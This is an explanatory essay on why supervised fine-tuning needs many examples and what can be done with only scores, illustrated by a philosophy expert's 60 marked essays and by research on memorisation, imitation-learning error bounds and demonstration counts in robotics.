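# Why fine-tuning needs many examples, and what can be done with only a few scores

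## Examples and scores: two kinds of feedback

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes how a language model writes by training it further on outputs worth imitating. Developers use it to turn a general-purpose model into an assistant, or to fit a model to one narrow task. SFT needs a collection of good outputs, which many people who want a better model don't have. Instead, they have judgements of outputs the model has already produced, and each judgement is often just a number. A teacher can mark an essay in minutes but may need days to write a better one. Examples and scores are both feedback, but they suit different training methods.

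### What a language model computes

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every word that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "so long and thanks for", and the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To write, the model draws a word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and computes again, repeating this many hundreds of times for an essay. Once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

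Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, tokens and words mostly coincide, but Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 12-word German title that comes to 27 tokens. An English essay of 1,500 tokens has a little over 1,000 words.

The probabilities come from a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training means adjusting these weights. The first and by far the largest round of training is pretraining, which often uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens of web pages, books and code, according to *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on how developers train models after this stage. At each position in the text, the training program compares the network's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable. The feedback is always the right word, not a rating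 of how bad the guess was. Jurafsky and Martin liken this to a parlour game devised by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in which a player guesses a text piece by piece and hears the right answer after each wrong guess.

To predict text well, a network has to learn grammar, some arithmetic, and facts such as who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. But it has only learned to continue text, which is not always what a user wants. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the pretrained GPT-3 may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as though it came from an exam paper. Lambert's example is the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B adds George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same model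 with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a much smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of examples, each pairing a prompt with an output the model should imitate. CSET describes fine-tuning as a way to channel abilities the model acquired in pretraining, and says nobody could produce enough examples to train a model from scratch. For example, a pretrained model has already been trained on Kant's writing and thousands of undergraduate essays about him, so fine-tuning mostly changes which of the many possible essays it writes.

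### Two records of the same essay

Suppose an expert in philosophy wants a language model to write better essays. She has read 60 of its essays, each about 1,500 tokens long, and given each a mark out of 100. She has written no comments on them and no example essays showing how to write a good one.

*Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* presents data of this kind from outside the classroom: philosophical positions, critiques of those positions, and human experts' ratings of the critiques. Its makers chose to rate arguments because they think people can judge an argument in its context more easily than the truth of a philosophical conclusion.

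Suppose one of the 60 prompts was: "You promised a dying friend, with nobody else present, to scatter her ashes at sea. Is it wrong to break the promise?" Here are the two records an expert could produce for it, with invented essay openings.

| | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question about the promise | The question about the promise |
| Essay | What the expert wants: "If breaking this promise is wrong, the wrong cannot lie in disappointing anyone. My friend is dead and nobody else knows. So either promises bind for some other reason, or this one has lapsed…" | What the model wrote: "Promises play a vital role in human society. Philosophers have long debated when we may break them. In this essay I will examine several perspectives…" |
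| Number | None | 62 |

Both records contain an essay, so they are easy to confuse. The model is meant to learn from the essay in the example, while the essay in the score record is only being judged, and the expert contributes only the number. The example would also have been the same whatever the model had written, whereas the 62 applies to one particular essay and doesn't show what score any other essay would have received.

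Training software separates examples from scores. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a manual page for the training library TRL, lists the data formats that each of the library's training programs accepts. The program for supervised fine-tuning takes either plain text or a prompt with its completion. Another format holds a prompt, a completion and a label of True or False. None of the listed formats has a column for a mark out of 100. The expert could set a pass mark of 60 and turn her marks into labels, but then a 62 and a 95 would get the same label.

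Some datasets contain both kinds of feedback. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) uses pairs of paragraphs, an AI-written draft and an edited version of it, each with a score from 1 to 10. Someone could train a model to imitate the edited paragraphs without using the scores. Without the edited paragraphs, only drafts and their scores would remain, much like the 60 essays.

### What "62 out of 100" teaches

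A student who gets an essay back marked "62" can judge how good it was only if he knows how the marker uses the scale. A 62 may be middling from one marker and excellent from another who never gives more than 65. Either way, he can't tell from the score what he should have written instead, or whether the problem was the vague opening, an objection he missed in the fourth paragraph, or a conclusion that claimed too much.

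The student can see that the model answer starts from what is odd about the case, and he can see where the objection comes and how much space it gets. But the model answer doesn't show him the faults in his own essay, which he has to find by comparing the two. It also doesn't show which of its features make it good and which merely happen to be there, so a student with only one model answer may copy its short sentences and miss its argument.

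Research on teaching suggests that the amount of information in feedback matters a great deal. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) pooled 435 studies of feedback in education. It reported each effect as *d*, the difference between two average results divided by the spread of individual results. Plain reward or punishment had an average effect of 0.24. Corrective feedback, which typically marks an answer right or wrong and supplies the correct one, reached 0.46. Feedback that also helped students monitor their own attention or motivation reached 0.99. The effects varied widely within each group. The parallel with language models is also loose, because a mark out of 100 is not quite a reward, and a student, unlike a training program, can dwell on a low mark or ask about it.

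Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) make much the same comparison for training language models in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They put a single score per attempt at one extreme and demonstrations at the other, since one demonstration can convey a full solution. Written comments lie in between, because a comment can locate an error or suggest a fix but takes less work to produce than a complete answer. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) adds that scores are hard to keep on a consistent scale across different kinds of task. The 60 essays could have this problem too, since a 62 for an essay on promises and a 62 for one on the logic of necessity might not represent the same quality, even from the same expert.

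People collect scores mostly because they are easier to produce than examples. Lambert remarks that it is easy to judge which of two poems is better and hard to write a masterpiece. The other reason is that supervised fine-tuning, as CSET notes, can teach a model to match the people who wrote its examples but not to exceed them. Judges are less limited by their own ability, if they are limited by it at all. People who cannot dance can still tell a good dancer from a bad one, and the expert may well recognise a better essay on promises than she could write herself.

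### Two ways for feedback to be sparse

People call feedback like hers "sparse", a word that covers two shortages, either of which can occur without the other. She has few scores, only 60 in all, and she has only one score for each 1,500-token output.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, study tasks where the total number of scores is limited because experts can judge the outputs well, but only a small number of them. To find out what unlimited judging would achieve, they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write 1,000-word stories, and had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, grade every attempt out of 100 in place of a human expert. The average grade rose by 39 points over up to about 100,000 graded attempts. Scores were plentiful in that run, but the feedback on each story was still sparse, because the training used only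 one number per story. The 60 essays amount to less than a thousandth of the graded attempts in that run.

Suppose the philosophy expert had marked only five essays, but had scored each essay's ten paragraphs separately. She would have 50 scores, fewer than before, but each would apply to only about 150 tokens. Hugging Face gives an example with a label for each step of an answer to the question of whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. The four steps are labeled True, True, False, and False. A single False for the whole answer would not have shown that the reasoning broke down at the third step, where 0.11 is treated as greater than 0.8.

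Finer scores seem to help. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that scoring each step of a model's reasoning works substantially better than scoring only the outcome, because it makes clearer which part of the answer deserves credit or blame. I'm less certain how far this applies to philosophy. The steps of a calculation are fairly easy to judge one at a time, but a paragraph that looks weak in the middle of an essay may set up the best point at the end.

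The two shortages need different remedies. If the expert marks another 600 whole essays, she will cover far more questions, but each mark will be as coarse as before. If she instead marks the original 60 paragraph by paragraph, she will learn more about where those essays fail, but nothing about how the model handles other questions. Neither remedy makes her marks more consistent. When the grader in Ye and Benton's story experiment scored the same piece repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If the philosophy expert is about as consistent, the gap between a 62 and a 65 could easily be chance, and she can't check with only one mark per essay.

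### Where a score could fit

She could still use her 60 records for supervised fine-tuning in two ways. She could delete the scores and train the model on the essays, but it would then learn to imitate essays like those it already writes, copying those that scored 35 as faithfully as those that scored 90. Or she could train the model to read a prompt and an essay and produce the score, such as "62". That is valid supervised training, but the model would learn to mark essays without getting better at writing them.

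Supervised training compares the model's predictions with a target text, token by token, so a model learning to write essays needs essays as targets, and a score cannot replace them. The scores may still be useful in other ways, though with only 60 of them it is far from obvious that any of these will work. The expert might use them in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and shifts towards those that earn high rewards, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains. She might also use them to select or improve outputs until they are good enough to serve as examples. Or she might train a grader to score new essays in her place, much as *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* does with expert ratings of critiques. Finally, she might use the scores to choose better prompts and drafts without changing the model's weights.

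## How supervised fine-tuning learns, and why one example is not enough

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights token by token, as pretraining does, but on the chosen examples. A single number, the loss, measures how far the model still is from an example:

loss = − Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

The sum runs over all the tokens in the example's output. A token with a predicted probability of 1 adds nothing, since log 1 is 0, and an improbable token adds a lot. Suppose the prompt is the question about the promise, and the example's whole output is "Promises can lapse". If the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss (with natural logarithms) is 0.69 + 1.61 + 2.30, or about 4.6. The product of these probabilities is 0.01, so the model had a one in a hundred chance of writing this sentence. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product,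 so lowering the loss always raises the chance of writing the sentence.

### One update

For the second word, suppose that only four words could follow "Promises". The network computes a number called a logit for each one, then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The table shows how one update changes them, using made-up probabilities from *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

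| Next word | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.26 |
| matter | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.22 |
| can (in the example) | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.43 |
| bind | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.09 |

The gradient of the loss for each word's logit is how fast the loss rises as that logit rises. It equals the word's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the word in the example and 0 for every other word. The training program moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. "Can" had a probability of 0.20 and a target of 1, so its logit rises by 0.80, and the other three logits fall by a total of 0.80. The step here is far larger than in real training, to make the effect visible. A second update would change the logits less, because "can" would start from a probability of 0.43.

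The update makes "Promises are" and "Promises bind" less likely, even though either could open a good essay. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, point out that the standard loss treats every token in the data as the one correct continuation, which it rarely is in real text. Li and colleagues observe that training keeps raising the probability of the example's token until it is near 1 and the alternatives are near 0, which is why fine-tuned models often write less varied text than the pretrained models they came from.

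In a real model, the program adjusts the weights, which changes the logits. The same weights produce the logits at every position and for every prompt, so a change that makes "can" more likely here also affects essays on other subjects, in both wanted and unwanted ways.

### No place for a mark

The supervised fine-tuning loss contains a prompt, the tokens of an output and the model's probabilities for those tokens, but no term for a score such as 62. The objective of reinforcement learning is the average reward of the model's own outputs, so its main input is a score. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) sets the two formulas next to each other, and the reward appears only in the one for reinforcement learning.

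So a model trained on the 60 essays as they are would copy the weak ones as faithfully as the strong ones. It may not learn much from them either, because it wrote them itself. If it follows "Promises" with "are" four times in ten, then "are" will be the target in about four in ten of the essays that reach that point. The logit for "are" goes up by 0.6 in those essays and down by 0.4 in the rest, so the average change is zero. With only 60 essays, the changes don't cancel exactly, and the model drifts towards whatever those essays happen to contain.

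She could use the marks by multiplying each essay's loss by its mark, 0.40 for an essay marked 40 and 0.85 for one marked 85. The model would still learn to copy the weaker essay, but about half as strongly. Xie and colleagues review several methods that multiply the loss in this way, some of them by a measure of quality. They also show that a multiplier between 0 and 1 has the same effect as mixing the example's token with the model's existing probabilities. The model learns less from that token, but it doesn't learn which other token would have been better. To push the model away from poor essays, she would first have to subtract something like the average mark, which would make this a form of reinforcement learning.

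### One example fits too many rules

If the expert writes one example essay herself, on the promise to the dying friend, the loss can use all of it. But the model is in the same position as the student with one model answer. The essay starts from what is odd about the case, but it is also written in the first person, has nine paragraphs, uses no semicolons, and mentions the sea. A model that learned any of these habits would fit the example equally well.

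A rough calculation shows how more examples help. Suppose an essay has 1,000 incidental yes/no features, such as whether it mentions Hume or whether its title is a question, and that two good essays match on each feature half the time by chance. With one example, the model could learn any of the 1,000 features. A second essay will match the first on about 500. Each further essay halves the number, so after n examples about 1,000/2ⁿ⁻¹ features are common to all of them, or about 62 after five examples and about one after eleven.

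Real essays require more than eleven examples because their features are correlated. Essays by one person resemble each other far more than they would by chance. Suppose the writer has 1,000 habits that each appear in nine out of ten of her essays. After eleven essays, around 314 of those habits will have appeared every time, and it takes about 66 essays to get down to one. Some features are even harder to rule out because they are correlated with quality itself. If her best objections always come in long paragraphs, adding more of her essays won't separate the objection from the paragraph's length unless she deliberately writes a strong objection in a short paragraph.

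The calculation also counts only single features and ignores combinations of them, of which there are vastly more. On the other hand, pretraining gives the model a head start by making some rules ("argue for a position") much easier to learn than others ("have nine paragraphs"). How much this helps has to be measured, and the number of examples people need in practice varies a great deal from task to task.

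### Learning the text instead of the task

A model with billions of weights can easily memorise a 1,500-token essay, bringing its loss on that essay almost to zero without learning any rule.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, studied this with documents about invented events, which no model could have seen in pretraining. They mixed repeated copies of the documents into ordinary web text, with fiction making up only 5% of the training samples. To test for memorisation, they gave the model the start of a document and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. Models soon overfitted the documents they had trained on and almost never completed the ones held back. When fiction made up half or all of the training data, the models memorised the text with no visible period of more general learning. An expert who fine-tunes only on her own essays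 is in the same situation as the all-fiction case, though she wants to teach a way of writing rather than facts.

They distinguish this word-for-word memorisation from stylistic memorisation, where a model picks up the formatting and favourite phrases of its training texts but gets the content wrong. Stylistic memorisation may be the bigger problem for essays, because a paragraph or two in the expert's style is easy to mistake for progress.

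Repeating examples makes things worse, and a small dataset leaves little choice but to repeat them. Training usually goes through the data several times, and each pass is called an epoch. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites SmolLM2, a small language model whose gains levelled off early when its developers repeated mathematics data for around ten epochs. Training on varied text seems to help more than training on condensed facts. In the FictionalQA experiments, models answered questions about the invented events worst after training on tidy lists of the facts, and better after training on varied documents such as news articles and blog posts.

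In reinforcement learning, a model can learn from a single problem by making many different attempts at it and getting a reward for each. Supervised fine-tuning on one example would instead give the model the same solution to copy every time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning on one mathematics problem reached 74% on a standard test, even as its answer to the training problem filled up with meaningless text.

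### Errors over a long essay

A single example also covers only one situation. An essay on promises doesn't show how to answer a question about the logic of necessity. Even a set of good essays covers only the situations a good writer gets into. None of them contains a muddled third paragraph, so none shows how to carry on after one. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in AI agents that book flights on the web. An agent trained only on successful bookings doesn't learn what happens when someone enters an invalid date.

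The gap matters because a model writes by continuing its own text. During training, it predicts each token of the expert's essay from the expert's earlier tokens. Afterwards, it continues from its own tokens, including any mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010) had in mind programs that learn to play video games by imitating a skilled player when they wrote the classic analysis of this problem, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. They showed that if the learner errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would get into, its expected total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, so doubling the number of steps can quadruple the excess.

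*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. If a learner makes an error with probability ε at each step, the chance that its first error comes at step t is ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹. A learner that is completely lost from then on loses all the remaining steps. At an error rate of one token in 10,000, about one 1,500-token essay in seven contains an error, and an essay that goes wrong loses roughly its second half on average. Averaged over all essays, the loss is about 107 tokens, compared with 0.15 if errors did not affect later tokens. At 3,000 tokens, the average loss rises to about 408.

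This bound describes the worst case. The theorem assumes that the loss at each step is at most 1 and that the error rate is known only in situations the expert encounters, and it allows for tasks in which one mistake makes every later step go wrong. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) confirms that such tasks exist, so improving the bound requires further assumptions. In an essay, one mistake usually does less damage, because a writer who has chosen an odd word can still finish the sentence sensibly. It is also unclear what counts as an error when several words would work.

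One remedy is a method called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert says what she would have done at each point the learner reached, and her answers are added to the training data. If the expert can recover from a typical mistake within a few steps, the damage then grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. The 60 marked essays provide one of the two things DAgger needs, a record of what the model writes by itself. But the expert's marks don't show what she would have written next at each point.

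For a long time, theorists took the T² problem to be a basic weakness of plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of it came from the way earlier work measured error. Earlier bounds counted the steps at which the learner's choice differed from the expert's. Foster and colleagues analysed the logarithmic loss, the one language models use, which in effect fits the probability of the whole output at once. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved, with probability at least 1 − δ:

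shortfall ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The shortfall is how much worse than the expert the learner scores on average, R is the range of possible total scores, |Π| is the number of different models the training could produce, and n is the number of examples. The formula does not depend on the length of the output if three conditions hold. First, one of the possible models must match the expert exactly. Second, R must not grow with length, as when a whole essay is marked out of 100. Third, |Π| must not grow with length, which is plausible when one set of weights produces every token, as in a language model.

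The result is favorable for long essays, but it helps little when there are few of them, because n in the formula counts essays. Sixty essays of 1,500 tokens contain 90,000 tokens, but they count as only 60 observations because the tokens within an essay depend on each other. The formula is also too loose to show how many examples are enough. For a network with 8 billion weights stored at 16 bits each, log|Π| could be as large as 90 billion, so with 60 examples the formula guarantees nothing. Fine-tuning works far better than that in practice, presumably because it starts from a pretrained model and doesn't have to search through every possible model.

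Real experts are also less predictable than the formula requires. A philosopher who answered the same question twice would write two different essays. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, in which the main term shrinks as 1/√n. Halving the shortfall then takes about four times as many examples instead of twice as many.

For philosophy essays, the hardest condition to accept is that some possible model matches the expert exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that without this condition, next-token training can miss a fairly good imitator among the possible models and settle on one whose errors grow with the length of the output. They also show that no loss that simply adds up over tokens avoids this problem entirely. There was a hint of this difficulty in the earlier experiments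 too. Imitators of a walking robot and of a video-game player did no worse on longer runs, but on a task of closing brackets in the right order, imitators fell further short of the expert as sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since the expert is more complicated to imitate on longer sequences.

Language models sometimes make more mistakes after making some. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as more words came in. The more errors the researchers planted in the record of a model's earlier answers, the less accurate its later answers became. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason at length before answering largely escaped it. The test involved no fine-tuning, and adding numbers is very different from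 writing philosophy, but it is easy to imagine a similar effect there. After an opening like "Promises play a vital role in human society", the most probable continuation is more sentences of the same kind.

### How the shortage shows

The usual way to catch a model memorising is to hold some examples back from training. OpenAI's guide to its fine-tuning service, which the company is winding down, recommends that these have roughly the same variety of prompts and responses as the rest. If the loss on the training examples keeps falling while the loss on the held-back ones starts to rise, the model is fitting details that don't carry over to new examples. The service saves a copy of the model after each epoch, so a user can go back to an earlier one. This check works poorly with only a handful of examples. Holding back one of five removes a fifth of the training data, and the result depends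 heavily on which example is held back.

Held-out loss can also mislead. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that after 20 epochs of training, a model's perplexity on test problems had risen to 16. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the model was as unsure of the reference answers as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens each time. It still got more than 70% of the problems right, by routes other than the reference solution. Essays have no final answer to check, so somebody has to read them to find out whether a rising loss means that the model is getting worse or only that it words things differently.

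Copied phrases are easier to spot. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) followed individual training texts over eight epochs and found that models tend to reproduce short runs of words from a text before they can recite it in full. This signal was less reliable in a small model of 1.4 billion weights for texts memorised late in training. A fine-tuned model might also answer one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, suggest why: training a model to give an answer to one prompt also makes that answer somewhat more likely for other prompts. A clear case would be an essay on lying that mentions ashes at sea because another training answer did.

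A fine-tuned model can do well on familiar prompts and badly on others, and this failure is hard to notice. Lin and colleagues produced it deliberately by training models on 3,981 moves from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. The instruction was always to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". During training, they also tested the models with a changed instruction, in which 1 meant up, 2 meant down and so on. Success on this version rose briefly and then fell to almost nothing. To find out whether the models had forgotten how to play, the researchers kept the new instruction but accepted the old words as answers, and the models did nearly as well as before. They could still solve the puzzles but had stopped following the instruction, which had never varied in training and so had never affected the right answer.

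As in the earlier calculation, the examples could not rule out a feature they all shared, in this case the wording of the instruction, even though there were almost 4,000 of them. When Lin and colleagues replaced the four words with random ones in each example and stated their meanings in the prompt, the models did much better on new instructions and about as well as before on the original version. They tested only puzzles and arithmetic games, and say that open-ended writing may be different. Still, if all of the philosophy expert's prompts ask whether some act is wrong, she would probably do better to write her next example for a prompt that asks for something else, such as the best objection to a view she holds.

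## How many examples are enough

When OpenAI offered fine-tuning to any developer, it required at least 10 examples in a training file. In its guide, the company said it had seen improvements with 50 to 100 examples and advised starting with 50 well-made ones and testing the result. If they helped, the developer should try adding more, and if they had no effect, the developer should rethink the task or the prompt before collecting more. OpenAI has since closed the service to new users. Fifty is still a reasonable first guess, though OpenAI warned that the right number varies greatly from one use to another.

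The guide's sample file shows how little a model can learn from ten examples. Each example pairs a question about the weather in a different American city with a call to a weather function for that city. A model could easily learn to make these calls, but all ten request the temperature in Celsius, so it couldn't learn from them when to choose Fahrenheit, which the function also allows.

Examples also vary in length, so counting them doesn't measure how much text there is. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) used four datasets from business customers. The average output was 167 tokens long in one and 3,019 in another. Fifty examples could therefore contain about 8,000 output tokens or about 150,000. Fifty philosophy essays would contain about 75,000.

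### A thousand good examples

The idea that a small dataset can be enough comes in large part from LIMA, a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which summarizes the study, 1,000 carefully chosen examples could match more than 50,000 noisy ones. The guide recommends that the examples cover many kinds of request, include both short and long answers, and contain no factual errors. Two 2025 projects applied the idea to mathematical reasoning, LIMO with about 800 worked solutions and s1 with 1,000. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that had already learned a lot of mathematics.

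LIMA's comparison changes both the number and the quality of the examples, so it doesn't show that 1,000 good examples work as well as 50,000 equally good ones. O'Neill and colleagues come closer to separating the two, because every example in their datasets had passed an evaluation built with the customer. Increasing the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 lowered the loss on held-back examples by about 20% on one task and 8% on another. These reductions were similar for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, so the benefit of more good examples depended mainly on the task.

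The first examples usually help most. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports results from fine-tuning Qwen-3-8B on 10% to 100% of an information-extraction dataset. The first 10% produced a large improvement, and the gains after 25% were modest.

### Few examples, many passes

Someone who can't get more examples can train on the same ones for longer. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested this on long worked solutions. They gave each training run up to 51,200 updates, one example at a time, and varied how many different examples those updates covered. The model Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions after one pass over 51,200 examples, and 38% after 128 passes over 400 examples.

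Much of the gain seems to come from the model learning to finish its answers within the 30,000-token limit, since an unfinished answer has no result to mark. The model finished only 24% of its answers after one pass, but 89% after 32 passes.

Kopiczko and colleagues also trained the model on solutions that reached the wrong answer. With 400 examples and 16 passes, it scored 40% on one year's mathematics competition, compared with 37% after training on correct solutions. It did better on the science questions too, but slightly worse on a second year's competition. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made them more instructive. Even so, 400 wrong answers can hardly have taught the model to get problems right. The result fits well with the researchers' suggestion that this kind of training mostly brings out abilities a model already has.

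These results don't show that 400 examples are as good as 51,200 in general, because training made only one pass through the larger set. In another experiment, the number of passes stayed at 16 while the number of examples rose from 400 to 1,600, and the benefit depended on the quality of the examples. The average score rose from 26.1% to 35.5% when a model with 8 billion weights had written the solutions, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% when a much weaker model had written them.

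O'Neill and colleagues found that with 5,000 examples, the loss on held-back examples was lowest after about two passes and then rose. Replacing repeated passes over the 5,000 examples with fresh examples lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons. These results are compatible with the benefits of repetition in the reasoning experiments, where the loss on held-back examples also rose even as the test scores improved. In the business tasks, an automatic judge's scores for output quality held steady or rose through eight passes.

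Repetition more clearly made models worse at following other instructions. For one task, accuracy on a general test of instruction-following fell from 73% after two passes to 34% after eight. Kopiczko and colleagues found no extra forgetting, but they used a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which wouldn't reveal this problem.

Training for many passes over the same examples is probably riskier for philosophy essays than for mathematics. A mathematics test checks only the final answer, so a model can reuse phrases from its training solutions without losing marks. An expert grading an essay would mark it down if she recognised sentences she had written for a different question.

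### Starting from a better model

Robotics shows the effect of prior ability more clearly, because people record demonstrations one at a time and researchers can control exactly how many a model gets. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) compares models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Two of them, π0 and the newer π0.5, share an architecture and differ mainly in their pretraining. On a suite of ten simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded 75% of the time after 25 demonstrations, while π0 managed 63% after 50. With all 432 demonstrations, both reached about 97%, so testing them only on the full dataset would not have revealed the difference.

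A larger model can have a similar advantage. In *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers kept the weights of vision-and-language models of different sizes fixed and trained a new component to turn the models' internal representations into movements. With five demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded 39.4% of the time with a model of 2 billion weights and 77.4% with one of 552 billion. Ten demonstrations with the large model gave slightly better results than 50 with the small one. The two models come from different developers, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

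These two studies count demonstrations differently. Chand and Villa Floran's 25 demonstrations are the total for all ten tasks, or two or three per task. ScaleVLA uses five per task, which makes 50 for a suite of ten.

A newer model can need more examples than an older one. Chand and Villa Floran also tested NVIDIA's GR00T models, and N1.5 learned from fewer demonstrations than its successors N1.6 and N1.7 on three of the four suites, even though NVIDIA had reported that each new version performed better than the last before any fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't use a model's general ability to predict how many examples it will need.

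At the other extreme, *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) trained very small language models, with no pretraining, to do household tasks in a text game. The requests leave out details, such as where to put an object, and the model has to ask for them. A model with 10 million weights learned from a larger model's successful games, with each decision counting as one example. It completed 5.2% of the tasks after training on the smallest set, 7.5% after 8,020 decisions, and 67.2% after the full set of 63,379. Games in the full set averaged about 12 decisions, so 8,020 decisions is only about 660 games.

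A developer who had stopped at 8,020 would have seen almost no benefit from the data and might have given up. Pretrained models can show the same pattern. On one suite, GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 0% of trials after 10 demonstrations, 0.5% after 15, 8.2% after 25 and 40.2% after 50. These results are a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's advice to rethink the task when 50 examples have no effect. The advice makes sense if the model can already do something close to what the examples show, but 50 examples may be too few to teach it a new skill.

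### What the examples have in common

Some faults in a dataset don't go away as it grows. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained a low-cost robot arm to put a green ball in a basket. In most of the recordings, the operator waited for a few seconds before moving. When trained with one of the methods, Diffusion Policy, the arm learned to wait too, and it failed to start in 106 of 110 trials. Using 200 demonstrations instead of 12 made little difference, because the larger dataset had the same fault. After Cowling cut the pauses from the recordings, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 trials.

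The equivalent in an essay might be an opening paragraph that only announces the topic. If all of the expert's examples began that way, another 50 like them would strengthen the habit.

Examples also need to be consistent in what they teach the model, even as they vary in other ways. Suppose two philosophers each write half of the example essays, and one always states her conclusion in the first sentence while the other always saves it for the end. If nothing in the prompts indicates who is writing, the loss is lowest when the model gives each kind of opening a probability of one half. Doubling the number of essays doesn't change those probabilities. The philosophers would do better to agree on one form, or to state in each prompt which form they want.

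The essays the expert has already marked can give her some idea of whether she would be teaching a style or a skill. If a few of the 60 are close to what she wants, the model can already write such essays, and the examples only have to make it do so more often. Perhaps 50 to 100 examples would be enough. If not even the best essay contains a serious objection to its own argument, she will probably need many more, and fine-tuning might not work at all.

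### Examples written for people

A handful of examples can be enough when people will read them. In 2022 the research organisation Ought offered between $200 and $2,000 for descriptions of tasks in AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* asked for 2 to 20 examples per task, each with an input and an ideal output. One task was to propose ideas for an open research problem and then criticise them.

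These examples look like fine-tuning data, but they were meant to specify the tasks. Ought said it needed so few because it wouldn't train models on them directly. Contributors also described the intended user and the user's goal. A person who reads this description and two examples can usually tell which features matter. Ought expected to collect much more data for the best tasks to train and test models, and it preferred tasks where somebody could easily produce more examples.

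The philosophy expert could likewise use two or three example essays to show a colleague what she is looking for, but those essays may not be enough to fine-tune a model.

### Measuring the number for one task

The number of examples needed depends on the model, the task and the examples themselves, so the dependable way to find it is to train on sets of increasing size and see how much each increase helps. Cowling's experiment is a good example of this method. He recorded 225 demonstrations and set aside 25, drawn from all of the recording sessions. He arranged the other 200 into nested subsets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200, each containing all the smaller ones. He chose the subsets at random before training anything.

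The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 40 trials at each size, for two of the models. ACT learned the task from scratch, apart from a pretrained image encoder, while π0.5 had already trained on many other robot tasks.

| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 25 | 11 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| 50 | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| 100 | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| 200 | 35 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

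ACT's curve was still climbing steeply at 50 demonstrations, so it made sense to record more. The curve for π0.5 was flat from 25 onwards, so more recordings would probably not have helped under the same training settings.

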